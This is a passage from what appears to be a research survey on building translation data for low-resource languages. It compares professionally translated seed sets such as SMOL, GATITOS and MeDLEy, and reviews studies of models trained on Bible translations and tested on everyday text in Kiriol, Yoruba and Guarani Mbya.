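The number of articles in a Wikipedia edition doesn't show how much people have written. The Cebuano Wikipedia, in a language of the Philippines, has about six million articles, more than almost any other edition. A program called Lsjbot created most of them by filling sentence templates with facts from databases about species and places. Although these articles are not translations, they repeat the same few sentence patterns millions of times in a model's training data. Machine translation is harder to count because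 an editor can correct all, some or none of an automatic draft. The HPLT figures don't separate Wikipedia from other websites, so they don't give a rate of machine translation for small Wikipedias. To estimate it, speakers would need to read a random sample of articles in each edition alongside the English versions and look for wording that follows the English too closely.

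## Do small professionally translated sets fill the gaps?

Google and Meta have also paid translators to produce small amounts of text in low-resource languages that is neither scripture nor machine output. Researchers call these collections seed sets because they are a starting point for a language and don't supply all the text a model needs. Two of them, GATITOS and SMOL, are among the five resources that Alastruey and colleagues describe as too formal, too religious and too focused on well-documented language families. A third, NLLB-Seed, comes from Meta's 200-language translation project, and Alastruey and colleagues made the fourth, MeDLEy.

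| Set | Source text | Size | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-Seed (2022) | English Wikipedia | about 6,000 sentences | 39 at first |
| GATITOS (2023) | English words and short phrases | about 4,000 entries | 26 at first, later over 170 |
| SMOL sentences (2025) | English web sentences, edited by hand | 863 sentences | 81 |
| SMOL documents (2025) | English documents generated by a language model | 66 to 584 documents per language | 100 |
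| MeDLEy (2026) | paragraphs by linguists in five languages | 605 paragraphs | 109 |

The two parts of SMOL together cover 115 languages. MeDLEy's paragraphs total about 34,000 words in English, less than a twentieth of the length of a complete English Bible. With so little text, the choice of sentences to translate matters a lot.

### Choosing what to translate

In *BILEX RX*, Jones, Caswell and colleagues (2023) built the GATITOS word list to fix basic vocabulary mistakes in machine translation. Google's models had learned many languages from untranslated text alone, and they confused words that appear in similar contexts. One model translated a wish to be a dog for a day as a wish to be a crocodile. The list includes common English words, numbers, months, days of the week, the names of the languages themselves and the Swadesh list, a set of basic words that linguists use to compare languages.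 About 93% of the entries are single words. The team checked the list by hand but later noticed that it had left in "simp" and "sh" by mistake.

*No Language Left Behind* built NLLB-Seed by picking topics at random from Wikimedia's list of 10,000 articles that every Wikipedia should have, then taking sentences from the matching English articles. These sentences are often hard to translate. Alastruey and colleagues later rated 54% of NLLB-Seed's texts at the top two levels of the European scale for language learners, compared with about 10% for both MeDLEy and SMOL's sentences.

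In *SMOL*, Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) tried to cover a long list of common English words with as few sentences as possible. The list combined the English side of GATITOS with the 2,500 most common words on the English web. Finding the smallest possible set of sentences takes far too long for a large collection, so the team used a greedy algorithm, which makes the choice that looks best at each step and never revisits it. The algorithm scores each sentence by the share of its words that are on the list and not yet covered. It then picks the top-scoring sentence, crosses its words off the list and scores the remaining sentences again.

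Suppose the list has seven words: mother, sells, fish, market, dog, cold and river. The table shows the scores of four sentences at each step.

| Sentence | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold fish. | **2 of 2 (100%)** | | |
| My mother sells fish at the market. | 4 of 7 (57%) | **3 of 7 (43%)** | |
| The dog likes the cold river. | 3 of 6 (50%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | **2 of 6 (33%)** |
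| My mother likes fish. | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |

The algorithm picks "Cold fish" first, then the market sentence, then the dog sentence, which completes the list. It skips the last sentence because it already has that sentence's useful words. "Cold fish" was unnecessary, since the market and dog sentences together cover all seven words, but scoring by share favours short sentences. An algorithm that counted missing words would have picked the market sentence first and finished in two steps.

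The algorithm had a worse problem on real web text, where it gave very high scores to meaningless strings made up almost entirely of common words. One example from Common Crawl is "Sell hand mood situation connect proper decision today spread true." The team called such strings honeypots and had a researcher remove them. At each step the researcher saw the 20 best sentences under several scores, some of which also favored sentences with more new words, and could pick, edit or discard any of them.

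The resulting 863 sentences cover 99.6% of the list. Random web sentences with the same total length cover about half of it, and the team needed almost 58,000 random sentences to match that coverage.

Before paying for any translations, Caswell and colleagues tested whether better word coverage leads to better translations. They took a translation model that had never seen parallel data in nine languages, including Catalan, Turkish and Xhosa, and tuned it on existing parallel data chosen in different ways. They measured the results with chrF, an automatic score from 0 to 100 based on how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a human one. The model scored 31.7 when tuned on data chosen for word coverage and 30.5 when tuned on data chosen at random. Two methods that weighed variety against quality did worse than random choice. The gain from word coverage is small, and the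 researchers doubt how far such tests carry over to languages with very little data.

The greedy method failed completely on whole documents, where honeypots had even more of an advantage. The team therefore had a language model write the documents in English. Each prompt used randomly chosen elements such as words to include, one of 600 topics, one of 50 tones or tenses, a type of text, and a persona such as a mother talking to her son. The team added prompts for recipes and for dialogues, which are closer to speech. Researchers then read more than 1,000 of the results and threw out the dull and formulaic ones. Because a machine had written the documents, three people checked the facts in each.

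Alastruey and colleagues chose MeDLEy's text by grammar instead of vocabulary. They listed 61 grammatical features, such as the past tense, polite forms and questions that invite agreement. Software combined four or five of these at random with one of five kinds of text: informative, dialogue, casual, narrative, or a user's request with a chatbot's answer. A linguist then wrote a paragraph of about two to five sentences to match the combination, in their native English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish or German. Linguists could drop a feature that made the text sound unnatural. Each language's paragraphs also had to include an idiom, a slang term, a filler such as "uh" and an emoji.

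Translation is meant to bring out the grammar that another language uses to express the same meaning. For example, the English phrase "in my house" has no special ending, but a Marathi translator has to use one that marks location.

### Who translated, and into which languages

SMOL's translators came through an agency that had worked with Google for years. The team told them not to use Google Translate and compared their translations with the tool's output. It also looked for duplicates and odd sentence lengths, and ran a language identifier over the text. It had no independent way to check fluency.

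Even so, the first delivery in Nko had so many errors that Nko researchers translated everything again. Nko is a written standard for the Manding languages of West Africa, with its own alphabet. The same researchers had already repaired NLLB-Seed in *Machine Translation for Nko* (2023). The English sentences in NLLB-Seed differed slightly between language files, so the researchers lined up all 6,193 entries across the existing languages and added Nko.

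Meta hired MeDLEy's translators through outside vendors and banned the translators from using AI. They could choose to work from any of eight widely spoken languages, including French, Hindi, Indonesian and Swahili. Each paragraph came with notes on its context. For example, English "we" can include or exclude the listener, but Indonesian has a separate word for each meaning, so a translator needs to know which one the writer meant.

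In SMOL, Google gave more text to languages with more speakers. Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Cantonese got all 584 documents, while most of the 34 languages in the smallest group got 66. Alastruey and colleagues chose MeDLEy's languages by whether professional translators were available, whether earlier sets had covered the language, and how well the list represented different language families. MeDLEy adds 92 languages that are in neither SMOL nor NLLB-Seed, but a language without professional translators would be hard to include in any of the four sets.

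Even so, SMOL's selection of languages doesn't follow the web's imbalance between families. About a third of the languages belong to Atlantic-Congo, almost twice that family's share of the world's languages, although the family has hardly any text on the web. Four are from the Americas, and none are from Australia or Papua New Guinea.

### What GATITOS added

Jones and colleagues trained a translation model of about 475 million parameters on web text in 208 languages, then trained a second model that also used GATITOS entries, treated as very short translated sentences. For languages with no other parallel data, the second model scored about five chrF points higher when translating from English, on both test sets. For languages that already had parallel data, the gain was about two points. Goan Konkani gained 11 points, while Maithili, a close relative of Hindi, lost about one. The paper's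 conclusion reports an average gain of about eight points for languages without parallel data, but the results for GATITOS alone support only five.

The gain shrank when the team trained larger models on ten times as much parallel data, this time adding both GATITOS and PanLex, a much bigger and noisier collection of dictionaries. The short, human-checked GATITOS list helped more than millions of unchecked word pairs. GATITOS languages without parallel data gained 2.2 points on one test set and 3.5 on the other. Across all languages without parallel data, including those that had only PanLex entries, the average barely changed or fell slightly on the first test.

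Full sentences helped much more than word lists. In ten of the lowest-resource languages, the word lists GATITOS and PanLex raised the average score on Wikipedia sentences from 21.1 to 24.4, while parallel text from public collections raised it to 33.6. Using both gave 34.2. But the parallel text had about 23 times as many words, so each word in the lists brought about six times as much improvement. The first few thousand words of any kind probably help most, so this doesn't show that longer lists would keep helping as much. Part of the sentences' advantage may come from the test, since the parallel text included NLLB-Seed, which also comes from Wikipedia.

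### Tuning Gemini on SMOL

Caswell and colleagues tuned Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model since superseded, to translate from English into SMOL's languages. Across the 80 language pairs that SMOL's sentences cover, the average chrF score rose from 35.6 to 38.3 with the sentences alone, to 38.9 with the documents added, and to 39.4 with GATITOS added as well. The untuned model scored 37.7, about half of the full gain, when its prompt included ten SMOL examples chosen for their similarity to the sentence being translated.

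The average hides very large differences between languages. Gemini's score in Ewe, which is spoken in Ghana and Togo, rose from 3.0 to 39.1. Ewe, Manipuri, Ga and Dombe together account for about 1.3 of the 3.3 points that SMOL added without GATITOS. A worldwide lack of Ewe text can't explain Gemini's initial score, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of the time, scored 37.8 without tuning.

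The team looked separately at 38 languages that are in both parts of SMOL and are supported by two dedicated translation systems, Google Translate and Meta's largest NLLB model. Tuning on SMOL raised Gemini's score in 19 of them and lowered it in the other 19, including by 3.4 points for Hausa and 5.1 for Chichewa. Even with GATITOS added, Gemini averaged 42.1 across the 38, compared with 43.2 for Google Translate. A seed set seems to help most when the model can barely write the language. The team did not try to optimise the training, so a better method might avoid some of the losses.

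Caswell and colleagues first trained Gemini to translate both into and from English, and its scores fell on every task. They traced the drop to SMOL's use of the same English text for every language. A model learning to translate into English practises writing each English sentence about 115 times in every pass through the data, and Gemini memorised those sentences. The team then trained only on translation from English, where the output differs for each language. They suspect that repeatedly reading the same English source also does some harm, but not enough to cancel the gains.

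The same could happen with any set that exists in many languages, including NLLB-Seed and MeDLEy. It makes such sets less useful than their total word counts suggest, because 115 translations of one sentence add only one sentence's worth of English.

### MeDLEy's own experiments

Alastruey and colleagues avoided this repetition by tuning a separate model for each language and direction. They used Bambara, Mossi, Wolof, Yoruba and Ganda, five African languages that all the compared sets cover. The base models were Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose language model, and a version of Meta's NLLB translation system that already supported all five languages. Each seed set supplied 215,000 tokens in all. The table shows average scores on Meta's BOUQuET test set in chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words.

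| Seed set | Llama, from English | Llama, into English | NLLB, from English | NLLB, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 14.5 | 31.8 | 39.4 |
| SMOL documents | 20.1 | 18.7 | 31.7 | 40.9 |
| SMOL sentences | 18.2 | 18.7 | 32.5 | 40.9 |
| MeDLEy | 19.6 | 20.4 | 30.6 | 43.1 |

Training on MeDLEy gave the best translations into English, by about two points. For translation out of English, Llama did slightly better with SMOL's documents, and NLLB did worse after training on MeDLEy than with no seed set. However, by another measure, the learned metric MetricX, Llama's translations into English got worse after tuning on any of the sets.

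Combining the full sets gave the best results for Llama, at 28.1 from English and 29.0 into English. But Alastruey and colleagues call what MeDLEy adds to the other sets "generally small". They suggest that ordinary fine-tuning may not be enough to teach a model a language from a few thousand sentences.

Spelling may have mattered as much as the choice of text. NLLB's loss after training on MeDLEy comes largely from Wolof, where its score fell from 33.6 to 24.3. The Wolof sample printed in the paper uses an informal, French-style spelling, with "wah" for the word officially spelled "wax". If the rest of the Wolof text is similar, a model that learns from it will score lower on a test that uses the official spelling. NLLB's score for Mossi also fell, from 34.3 to 17.8, after training on SMOL's documents. Caswell and colleagues report that their Mossi translators followed several different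 spelling conventions, and they plan to release a standardised version. Neither team tested whether spelling caused these drops, but choosing source sentences carefully can't correct nonstandard spelling in the translations.

Alastruey and colleagues also compared MeDLEy with NLLB-Seed in Bambara, Dinka and Fulfulde, again with equal amounts of text. Translating from English, Llama scored 6.5 points higher with MeDLEy than with NLLB-Seed on BOUQuET, but only 1.1 points higher on FLORES+, whose sentences come from Wikipedia, news and travel guides and are more like NLLB-Seed's. BOUQuET may favour MeDLEy because the same team made both and they share many kinds of text, such as conversation, narration and instructions.

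The languages that need a seed set most are missing from these comparisons. MeDLEy covers 79 languages that NLLB doesn't support. The team expects larger gains for those languages but had no tests to measure them. The experiments also don't show what a seed set adds when a model has only a Bible to learn from, which is the subject of the next section.

### Are the sets formal or religious?

None of the four sets is religious, so that part of the claim is wrong for GATITOS and SMOL. GATITOS is hardly formal, because most of its words are equally at home in formal and everyday language. SMOL's documents deliberately vary in register. The criticism that there is too little dialect doesn't quite fit SMOL either, since it includes Moroccan, Egyptian, Tunisian, Libyan and Sudanese Arabic.

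Alastruey and colleagues' grammar counts support this. The table shows each feature's share of the forms of its type in each set's English text.

| Feature | SMOL sentences | SMOL documents | NLLB-Seed | MeDLEy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person ("I", "we") | 18% | 21% | 3% | 32% |
| Second person ("you") | 15% | 10% | under 1% | 14% |
| Commands | 15% | 3% | under 1% | 9% |
| Passive voice | 11% | 8% | 20% | 6% |

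NLLB-Seed is the most clearly formal of the four sets, though it isn't one of the five resources in the claim. It reads like the encyclopedia it came from, with almost no commands and hardly any sentences addressed to "you".

To compare whole categories, the team used entropy, which is higher when a text spreads its choices more evenly:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of option $i$. For grammatical person, an even three-way split would give an entropy of 1.10. MeDLEy scores 0.97, SMOL's sentences 0.86, its documents 0.81 and NLLB-Seed 0.13. Although MeDLEy was designed around grammar, it had the highest entropy in only five of nine categories.

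Formality is hard to measure in English, which has only one common word for "you", so the team also examined Hindi, where speakers choose between polite and familiar forms. An even split between the two would score 0.69. MeDLEy scored 0.60, SMOL 0.07 and NLLB-Seed zero. However, the SMOL and NLLB-Seed sentences were machine-translated into Hindi for this test, and translation software may default to the polite form, so the real gap could be much smaller.

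### English at the source

These sets have their own bias because nearly all of their text started in English. Caswell and colleagues acknowledge that this has "obvious biases". Translators may produce stiff phrasing that follows the English, some languages have few translators who are fluent in English, and the text lacks subjects specific to other cultures. The team chose English anyway because its researchers could read, check and edit every sentence. Even SMOL's pairs of Swahili with Arabic, or Amharic with Mandarin, began as translations from English. The NLLB-Seed team similarly warns about English-centred topics and awkward, overly literal wording.

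The vocabulary has the same problem. If a language has one word for an older brother and another for a younger one, a set translated from an English word list will include only one of them. A greedy algorithm that covers every common English word can't detect which common words of Ewe or Dinka it has missed. Caswell and colleagues recommend that future sets start from authentic text in other languages, on subjects that matter to their speakers, though they expect this to take much more work.

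MeDLEy partly answers this criticism because its paragraphs come from five source languages and draw on more than one culture. But four of the five languages are Indo-European, and none is low-resource. All the paragraphs also went through English before reaching the translators. One that began in Spanish was translated into English, then Indonesian, then Batak, a language of Sumatra. In the English translation, a civil servant who had been slower than a tortoise became as slow as a snail.

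To see how much grammar survives translation, the team tracked ten features through translations of 120 Russian and Spanish paragraphs. Commands always survived, and the past tense survived about nine times in ten or better. Unusual word order, which Russian and Spanish use for emphasis, mostly disappeared in English, but some of it returned in the next translation. When Spanish paragraphs had it, none of the English versions kept it, but a third of the Russian versions made from that English had it. The test was easy because it covered three large European languages, and the team did not run it on any of the 109 languages MeDLEy is for.

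There is better evidence for letting translators work from languages other than English. When Meta commissioned translations of BOUQuET, vendors that translated only from English cost more, delivered poorer work and left much of it unfinished. Allowing translation from French, Indonesian, Swahili and Spanish made it easier to find translators.

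## What happens when a model trained on scripture meets everyday text?

Translation systems for small languages often have little training text besides a Bible translation, but their users want to translate messages, news and instructions. Researchers have measured this mismatch by training models on scripture and testing them on other writing, most thoroughly for Kiriol, the Portuguese-based creole of Guinea-Bissau in West Africa.

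### Guinea-Bissau Creole

About 350,000 people speak Kiriol as their first language and 1.5 million as a second, and more than 90% of Guinea-Bissau's population uses it. Rowe, Gow-Smith and Hepple (2025), in *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain*, found almost no public digital text in Kiriol apart from religious material and dictionaries. They gathered 38,578 passages with versions in Kiriol, Portuguese and English. Of these, 29,876 are Bible verses and 7,099 are paragraphs from the Jehovah's Witnesses, nearly all from *The Watchtower*. The other 1,603 are example sentences from a Kiriol–Portuguese dictionary, on subjects such as food, family and work.

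The team set aside 1,000 dictionary sentences as a test of everyday language. It trained models from scratch to translate in four directions, between Kiriol and either English or Portuguese, with five copies of each to even out the effect of chance. It scored them with BLEU, an automatic measure from 0 to 100 of how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one.

After training on about 36,000 religious passages, the models averaged 4.23 on the dictionary sentences. They averaged about 20.6 on Bible verses not seen in training, so they had learned something about translating scripture but could use very little of it elsewhere. The table shows the average scores over the four directions when the team added other text.

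| Training text | BLEU on dictionary sentences |
|---|---|
| Bible | 3.7 |
| Bible and *Watchtower* | 4.2 |
| The same, plus 1,983 single words from the dictionary | 4.9 |
| The same, plus 300 dictionary sentences | 8.2 |
| The same, plus 600 dictionary sentences | 9.7 |
| The same, with the 600 sentences repeated five times | 10.9 |
| The same, with the 600 sentences repeated ten times | 10.0 |
| All sources, with the 600 sentences repeated five times | 11.9 |

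A few hundred everyday sentences, less than 2% of the training text, raised the score by 4.0 to 6.7 points. Single words helped much less, although 284 of them also appear in the test sentences. Adding the dictionary sentences hardly changed the scores on Bible verses.

Sentence length explains part of the original failure. Training on only the shorter half of the religious passages gave an average score of 3.3 on the dictionary sentences, compared with 1.2 for the longer half. The dictionary sentences are short, and a model trained mostly on long verses has had few short examples to learn from.

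Rowe and colleagues then asked a native speaker also fluent in English and Portuguese to rate translations from 1 to 5 for meaning and fluency. In each direction, the speaker rated 25 sentences from a model trained on religious text and the same 25 from a model that had also learned from the 600 dictionary sentences, with ten human translations mixed in as a check. The two models got almost the same ratings, and the second was not consistently better. The team suspects both models' translations were still too poor for a reader to notice the difference.

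The BLEU gain is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than its size suggests. The added sentences and the test sentences come from one dictionary, so they share its brevity, subjects and author's habits, and a model can score higher just by learning the dictionary's phrasing. The gain might be smaller on text messages or a radio interview, which the team didn't test. Scores of 4 and 12 are also both near the bottom of the scale, where getting a few common words right can noticeably raise the score. On the other hand, one reader judging 25 sentences per model could easily miss a modest improvement. The experiment strongly supports the claim that scripture alone prepares a model badly for other writing, but it is much less convincing on whether adding 600 sentences fixes the problem.

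Translation from Portuguese into Kiriol usually scored highest, probably because Kiriol takes most of its vocabulary from Portuguese. Translation might be even worse for a language without such a close relative. Rowe and colleagues expect a usable Kiriol system to need either a model already trained on many languages or much more varied text from Kiriol speakers.

### From scripture to the news in Yoruba

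Yoruba, one of the main languages of Nigeria, has far more religious text than Kiriol, so it can show whether more text makes up for a narrow range of subjects. *Natural Language Processing for African Languages*, a doctoral thesis by Adelani (2022), describes translation models trained on the Yoruba Bible, on the Jehovah's Witnesses corpus JW300, or on both. The test sentences came from MENYO-20k, a set of 20,000 translated sentences from news, TED talks, books, proverbs and computing. Another 10,000 sentences from the set were available for training. The table gives BLEU scores for the news sentences only.

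| Training text | News, into Yoruba | News, into English |
|---|---|---|
| Bible | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| JW300 | 6.4 | 8.4 |
| JW300 and Bible | 6.7 | 9.5 |
| JW300 and Bible, then tuned on 10,000 mixed sentences | 10.2 | 12.5 |
| All three together, then tuned on the mixed sentences again | 10.9 | 14.0 |

The model trained on the Bible alone could hardly translate news, and Adelani blames the Bible's small size for its low scores. The model trained on JW300 did much better. JW300 has more than 400,000 Yoruba sentences, over ten times as many as a Bible, and consists mostly of modern magazine prose, so its advantage could come from more text, more suitable text, or both. Adding the 10,000 mixed sentences then raised scores by about three points in each direction, more than adding the whole Bible to JW300 did.

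The loss also depends on the subject. When translating into English, the model trained on JW300 and the Bible scored 14.4 on TED talks but only 9.5 on news and 7.8 on computing. Adelani suggests that religious texts are fairly good preparation for talks because both contain long monologues. Adding the mixed sentences to the training text hardly helped with books, which were already close to the religious prose. It helped most with computing, where about 1,000 new sentences on the subject raised the score from 7.8 to 12.4 into English and from 4.9 to 10.5 into Yoruba.

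Starting from a model pretrained on many languages worked better than starting from scratch, at least for translating into English. The pretraining corpus for Google's mT5, released in 2020, included some Yoruba. After tuning on the 10,000 mixed sentences, mT5 scored 11.2 on news into Yoruba and 16.4 into English, without needing hundreds of thousands of religious sentences. *A Few Thousand Translations Go A Long Way!* (Adelani, Alabi and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to news in 16 African languages. According to the thesis, which widens this to 21 languages, the most effective method was to tune a large pretrained translation model on a small amount of high-quality news text. The project aimed for 2,000 to 5,000 translated sentences per language.

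BLEU scores from different studies are hard to compare because a low score can reflect spelling rather than lost meaning. When translating into Yoruba, Google Translate scored 3.7 on the whole test, while the best-tuned model in the thesis scored 12.4 before it learned from machine-made translations. But when native speakers rated how much of the meaning came through, they gave Google 3.69 out of 5 and the tuned model 3.12. Google's output left out many of the marks that Yoruba writes above and below letters, and BLEU counts words without them as wrong. Readers found the output less fluent but still understood it. Where both measures exist, the speakers' ratings are the better guide.

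### Can the distance between texts predict the loss?

If the mismatch between training text and everyday text causes the failure, measuring that mismatch should predict a model's score before anyone trains the model. Khiu, Toossi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Predicting Machine Translation Performance on Low-Resource Languages*, using translation from English into Hindi, Gujarati, Kannada, Sinhala and Tamil. Their results came from separate copies of mBART, a multilingual model that Meta released in 2020, each trained on 1,000 to 50,000 sentence pairs taken either from the Bible or from government and news text.

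The table averages results over the five languages for models tuned on 25,000 pairs. The scores use spBLEU, which counts pieces of words instead of whole words. The last test, FLORES, contains general text.

| Tuned on | Bible test | Government or news test | FLORES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | 31.8 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Government or news text | 2.5 | 38.6 | 14.3 |

Each model did well on the kind of text it was trained on and very badly on the other. On FLORES, the general test, models trained on 1,000 pairs of government or news text scored as well as models trained on 25,000 Bible verses for Kannada, and higher for the other four languages. Going from 1,000 to 25,000 verses raised the average FLORES score by only about 1.5 points.

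To put a number on the mismatch, the team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions, such as how often each word occurs in two collections of text. If word $w$ has frequency $P(w)$ in the training text and $Q(w)$ in the test, and $M(w)$ is the average of the two, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}.$$

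The divergence between two texts is 0 when their word frequencies are identical and 1 when they have no words in common. If one text is half "lord" and half "bread", and the other is half "bread" and half "phone", the shared word adds nothing to the divergence and the two unshared words bring it to 0.5.

Across all the experiments, translation scores tended to fall as the training and test texts grew further apart, with a correlation of −0.92, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line fall. The correlation between scores and the amount of training text was only 0.25. Measures of how much each language differs from English had almost no relation to the score.

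The high figure is partly a result of the study's design. Most of the test results fall into two groups, one where the training and test text came from the same source and one where they didn't, and almost any measure that separates the groups will correlate strongly with the scores. The training sets came in only four sizes, and all five languages are South Asian and about equally distant from English, so differences between languages had little chance to show up. Khiu and colleagues also found that the scores varied a great deal when the texts were similar, so the measure predicts failure more reliably than success.

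### What goes wrong in the output

Missing vocabulary is the obvious explanation for the failures, since the Gospels have no words for things like passwords or bus tickets. Hutchinson repeats an older observation that parallel Bibles help a system with "arise!" and "Cain fought with Abel" but not with concepts specific to the world's many cultures.

Missing words are only part of the problem. In the Yoruba experiments, JW300 contained 91% of the English vocabulary in the computing test. Yet a language model trained on JW300 was about as uncertain of each next word in that test as if it were choosing among 765 equally likely words. Adelani found only a weak link between the share of known words and the translation score. Words such as "window" and "save" occur in religious magazines, but in a software manual they have other meanings and appear in different combinations.

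About 8,000 people speak Guarani Mbya, mainly in southern and south-eastern Brazil. In *Quantifying the Ethical Dilemma of Using Culturally Toxic Training Data*, Domingues, Pinhanez and colleagues (2024) tuned a 2019 German-to-English translation model to translate Guarani Mbya into English. They trained one version on 6,340 New Testament verses, another on 3,155 sentences taken mostly from a dictionary and traditional stories, and a third on both. They tested the versions on 300 sentences from the dictionary and stories, and printed the results sentence by sentence.

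| Meaning of the Guarani sentence | Tuned on the Bible | Tuned on the Bible and dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| A giant lived long ago. | "there were two men in the crowd" | "long ago there lived a giant" |
| Is your father home? | "but what do you want me to do for you" | "your father is?" |
| My brother went off and saw a snake. | "when he came to my house, he saw me" | "my brother went and saw the snake" |
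| Someone from the hare village is coming. | "you are one of the twelve living creatures" | "there comes the tapixi village" |
| In the evening the birds sang, but the man could not get loose. | "but the spirit of the spirit is in the spirit…" | "and the one who drinks the spirit remains in it…" |

The Bible-trained model wrote fluent, biblical English that had almost nothing to do with the source text. Such errors can be more harmful than garbled sentences, because a reader who doesn't know Guarani can't tell that anything is wrong. The model tuned on both datasets got simple sentences right but sometimes fell back on scripture for harder ones.

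Domingues and colleagues read all 300 translations from the mixed model and marked 14 (4.7%) as possibly biblical. Two are obvious. In one, a hunter who had killed three tapirs "killed three of the jesus", and the other mentions a hat that would belong to Jesus. In a third, a character whose foot got stuck instead "washed his feet". Several others are doubtful. The team counted a translation that ends in "adjective subordinate prayer", but this is almost certainly a grammar note from the dictionary, which a translation program had put into English for the training data. The Portuguese word *oração* means both "prayer" and "clause". The team also published no count for the model trained without the Bible, so it isn't clear how many of the 14 came from scripture.

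The first large parallel corpus for Tangkhul, a language of northeast India, is four-fifths Bible verses. Vashai and Maiti fine-tuned ByT5, a 2021 Google model, on this corpus and reported a BLEU score of 39.97 for translation into English. Such a good score can hide poor performance on everyday text, because the test sentences came from the same corpus and were probably mostly Bible verses too. At least 22 of the 3,856 test sentences must also have been in the training data, since the split described in the paper leaves only 3,834 sentences outside it. If the team drew the test set at random from the whole corpus, most of the test sentences could have been in the training data.

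The system made noticeable errors on conversational sentences. It translated a sentence meaning "Today I will drink more water" as "Ill drink a little milk today" and one meaning "Stop hanging out at night" as "No night exploration again?". The first error may come from an everyday form or spelling that the model had rarely seen, since the sentence spells the word for water *taru*, while the paper elsewhere gives *tara*. The Bible mentions water often, so the concept was not missing from the training data. Vashai and Maiti list the Bible's archaic vocabulary, rigid sentence patterns, repeated formulas and many proper names among the biases in their corpus. They say the system may do poorly on modern subjects.

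The best-known case in a public product involved Google Translate. In July 2018 the technology site Motherboard reported that typing "dog" about twenty times with Maori as the source language produced an English warning about the end times and the return of Jesus. Other nonsense input produced similar messages in several languages with little translated text. Outside researchers thought religious training text was a plausible cause. Google attributed the output to the meaningless input and did not say whether its training data included scripture. Because the input was so artificial, the episode doesn't show how often scripture appeared in ordinary translations, but it fits the Guarani pattern, in which a model given input it can't interpret falls back on the kind of text most common in its training data.

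Most of these results come from models released between 2019 and 2021, or from small ones trained from scratch. Gonçalves, Cavalin and Pinhanez (2025) provide some newer evidence in *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages*. They tuned Meta's 200-language NLLB model from 2022 on 3,319 non-religious sentence pairs in Guarani Mbya and 6,699 in Nheengatu, a related language of the Brazilian Amazon. Scores on chrF, which compares runs of characters, rose from 15.8 to 40.2 for translation from Guarani Mbya into Portuguese and from 17.3 to 66.9 for translation from Nheengatu. With only 500 pairs, Nheengatu reached 41.4. A version of NLLB more than five times larger did no better for either language.

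The model had already been trained on Paraguayan Guarani, a close relative of both languages, which may explain part of the gain over starting from scratch. Many of the Nheengatu translations were nearly perfect, possibly because some test sentences closely resemble training sentences from the same books. The study didn't train a version on scripture, and none of the experiments in this section used the leading general-purpose models of 2026. Those models may well need less text to learn a new language, but no experiment here tested how much biblical style they would pick up from a Bible.

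### Should developers use scripture at all?

The experiments give developers a technical reason to look for other text. Some researchers also argue that scripture is the wrong training material for Indigenous languages, even where it improves a model's scores.

Domingues and colleagues object first on historical grounds. They describe how missionaries in the Americas used Bible translations in conversion campaigns that went along with violence and colonial rule, and they cite Dakota and Californian Indigenous writers who call the Bible a tool of that process. They call the text "culturally toxic" in this setting, while acknowledging that it is sacred to millions of people, including members of Indigenous communities. They also object that some of the translators were not language specialists and made linguistic mistakes. A model trained on such a translation would learn those mistakes.

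Hutchinson puts more weight on consent. Speakers of a language have rarely had a say in whether its Bible translation becomes training data, and the translators usually had a very different purpose, to win converts. If a developer pays a missionary organisation for its translations, the money may also support further missions. Hutchinson cites the Kenyan legal scholar Makau Mutua, who argues that freedom of religion does not ensure fair competition when one side arrives with schools, clinics and outside money. Mutua calls the result cultural genocide. Hutchinson thinks the term is valid in some cases and perhaps too strong in others, where communities mixed the new religion with their own.

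Researchers have mostly ignored these questions. Hutchinson found that when papers in the field describe the Bible, they mostly praise its availability, size and number of languages, and seldom mention that it is a religious book. None of the surveyed papers that tested translation systems on the Quran discussed the ethics of doing so, although many Muslims consider translating it sensitive.

The objection about slanted output has the least evidence. Hutchinson describes possible harms and counts how often researchers use scripture, but doesn't measure harm. The Guarani study offers a measurement, but it covers 300 sentences and has no baseline. There is better evidence that communities worry about what AI might produce in their languages. The First Peoples' Cultural Council (2026), which supports Indigenous languages in British Columbia, reports concerns about tools that generate offensive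 or culturally inappropriate material, and about AI imitating community members' voices without permission, especially the voices of those who have died. The council advises communities to settle their own goals before they adopt the technology and not to rush into partnerships. These concerns apply to any training data, whether religious or not.

The main argument for training on scripture is that many languages have nothing else. Vashai and Maiti describe Bible corpora as a resource of last resort. Before their work, Tangkhul had no translation model, and a system trained only on the conversations and stories in their corpus would have had about 7,000 sentence pairs. A flawed first system can give speakers something to correct and add to, though the paper doesn't test this. It also doesn't compare its model with one trained on only the 7,000 non-biblical pairs, which would show what the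 Bible contributed.

The Guarani study made that comparison, and its results support both sides. A model trained only on dictionary and story sentences got a BLEU score of 11, while one trained only on the New Testament got 7, despite having twice as many sentence pairs. Training on just 500 of the dictionary and story sentences gave a score of 6, about the same as training on all the verses. Adding New Testaments in 38 other Indigenous languages to the Guarani one didn't help, and that model scored 6. But training on the Guarani New Testament together with the dictionary and story sentences gave a score of 15. Judging by these scores, a developer with a few thousand everyday sentences would lose a noticeable amount of quality by leaving out the Bible, but a model trained only on the Bible is nearly useless for everyday sentences.

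Some communities also value these translations. Hutchinson cites work on Indigenous communities that used them to keep their languages alive under colonial pressure. The Anindilyakwa people of Groote Eylandt, off northern Australia, reinterpreted the missionaries' Christianity. Recordings of the Bible in Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language, are still subject to the community's customs about the voices of people who have died. Nobody can therefore assume that a community will reject its Bible as training data. We can't tell from these cases how common either view is, and none of these papers surveyed speakers about it.

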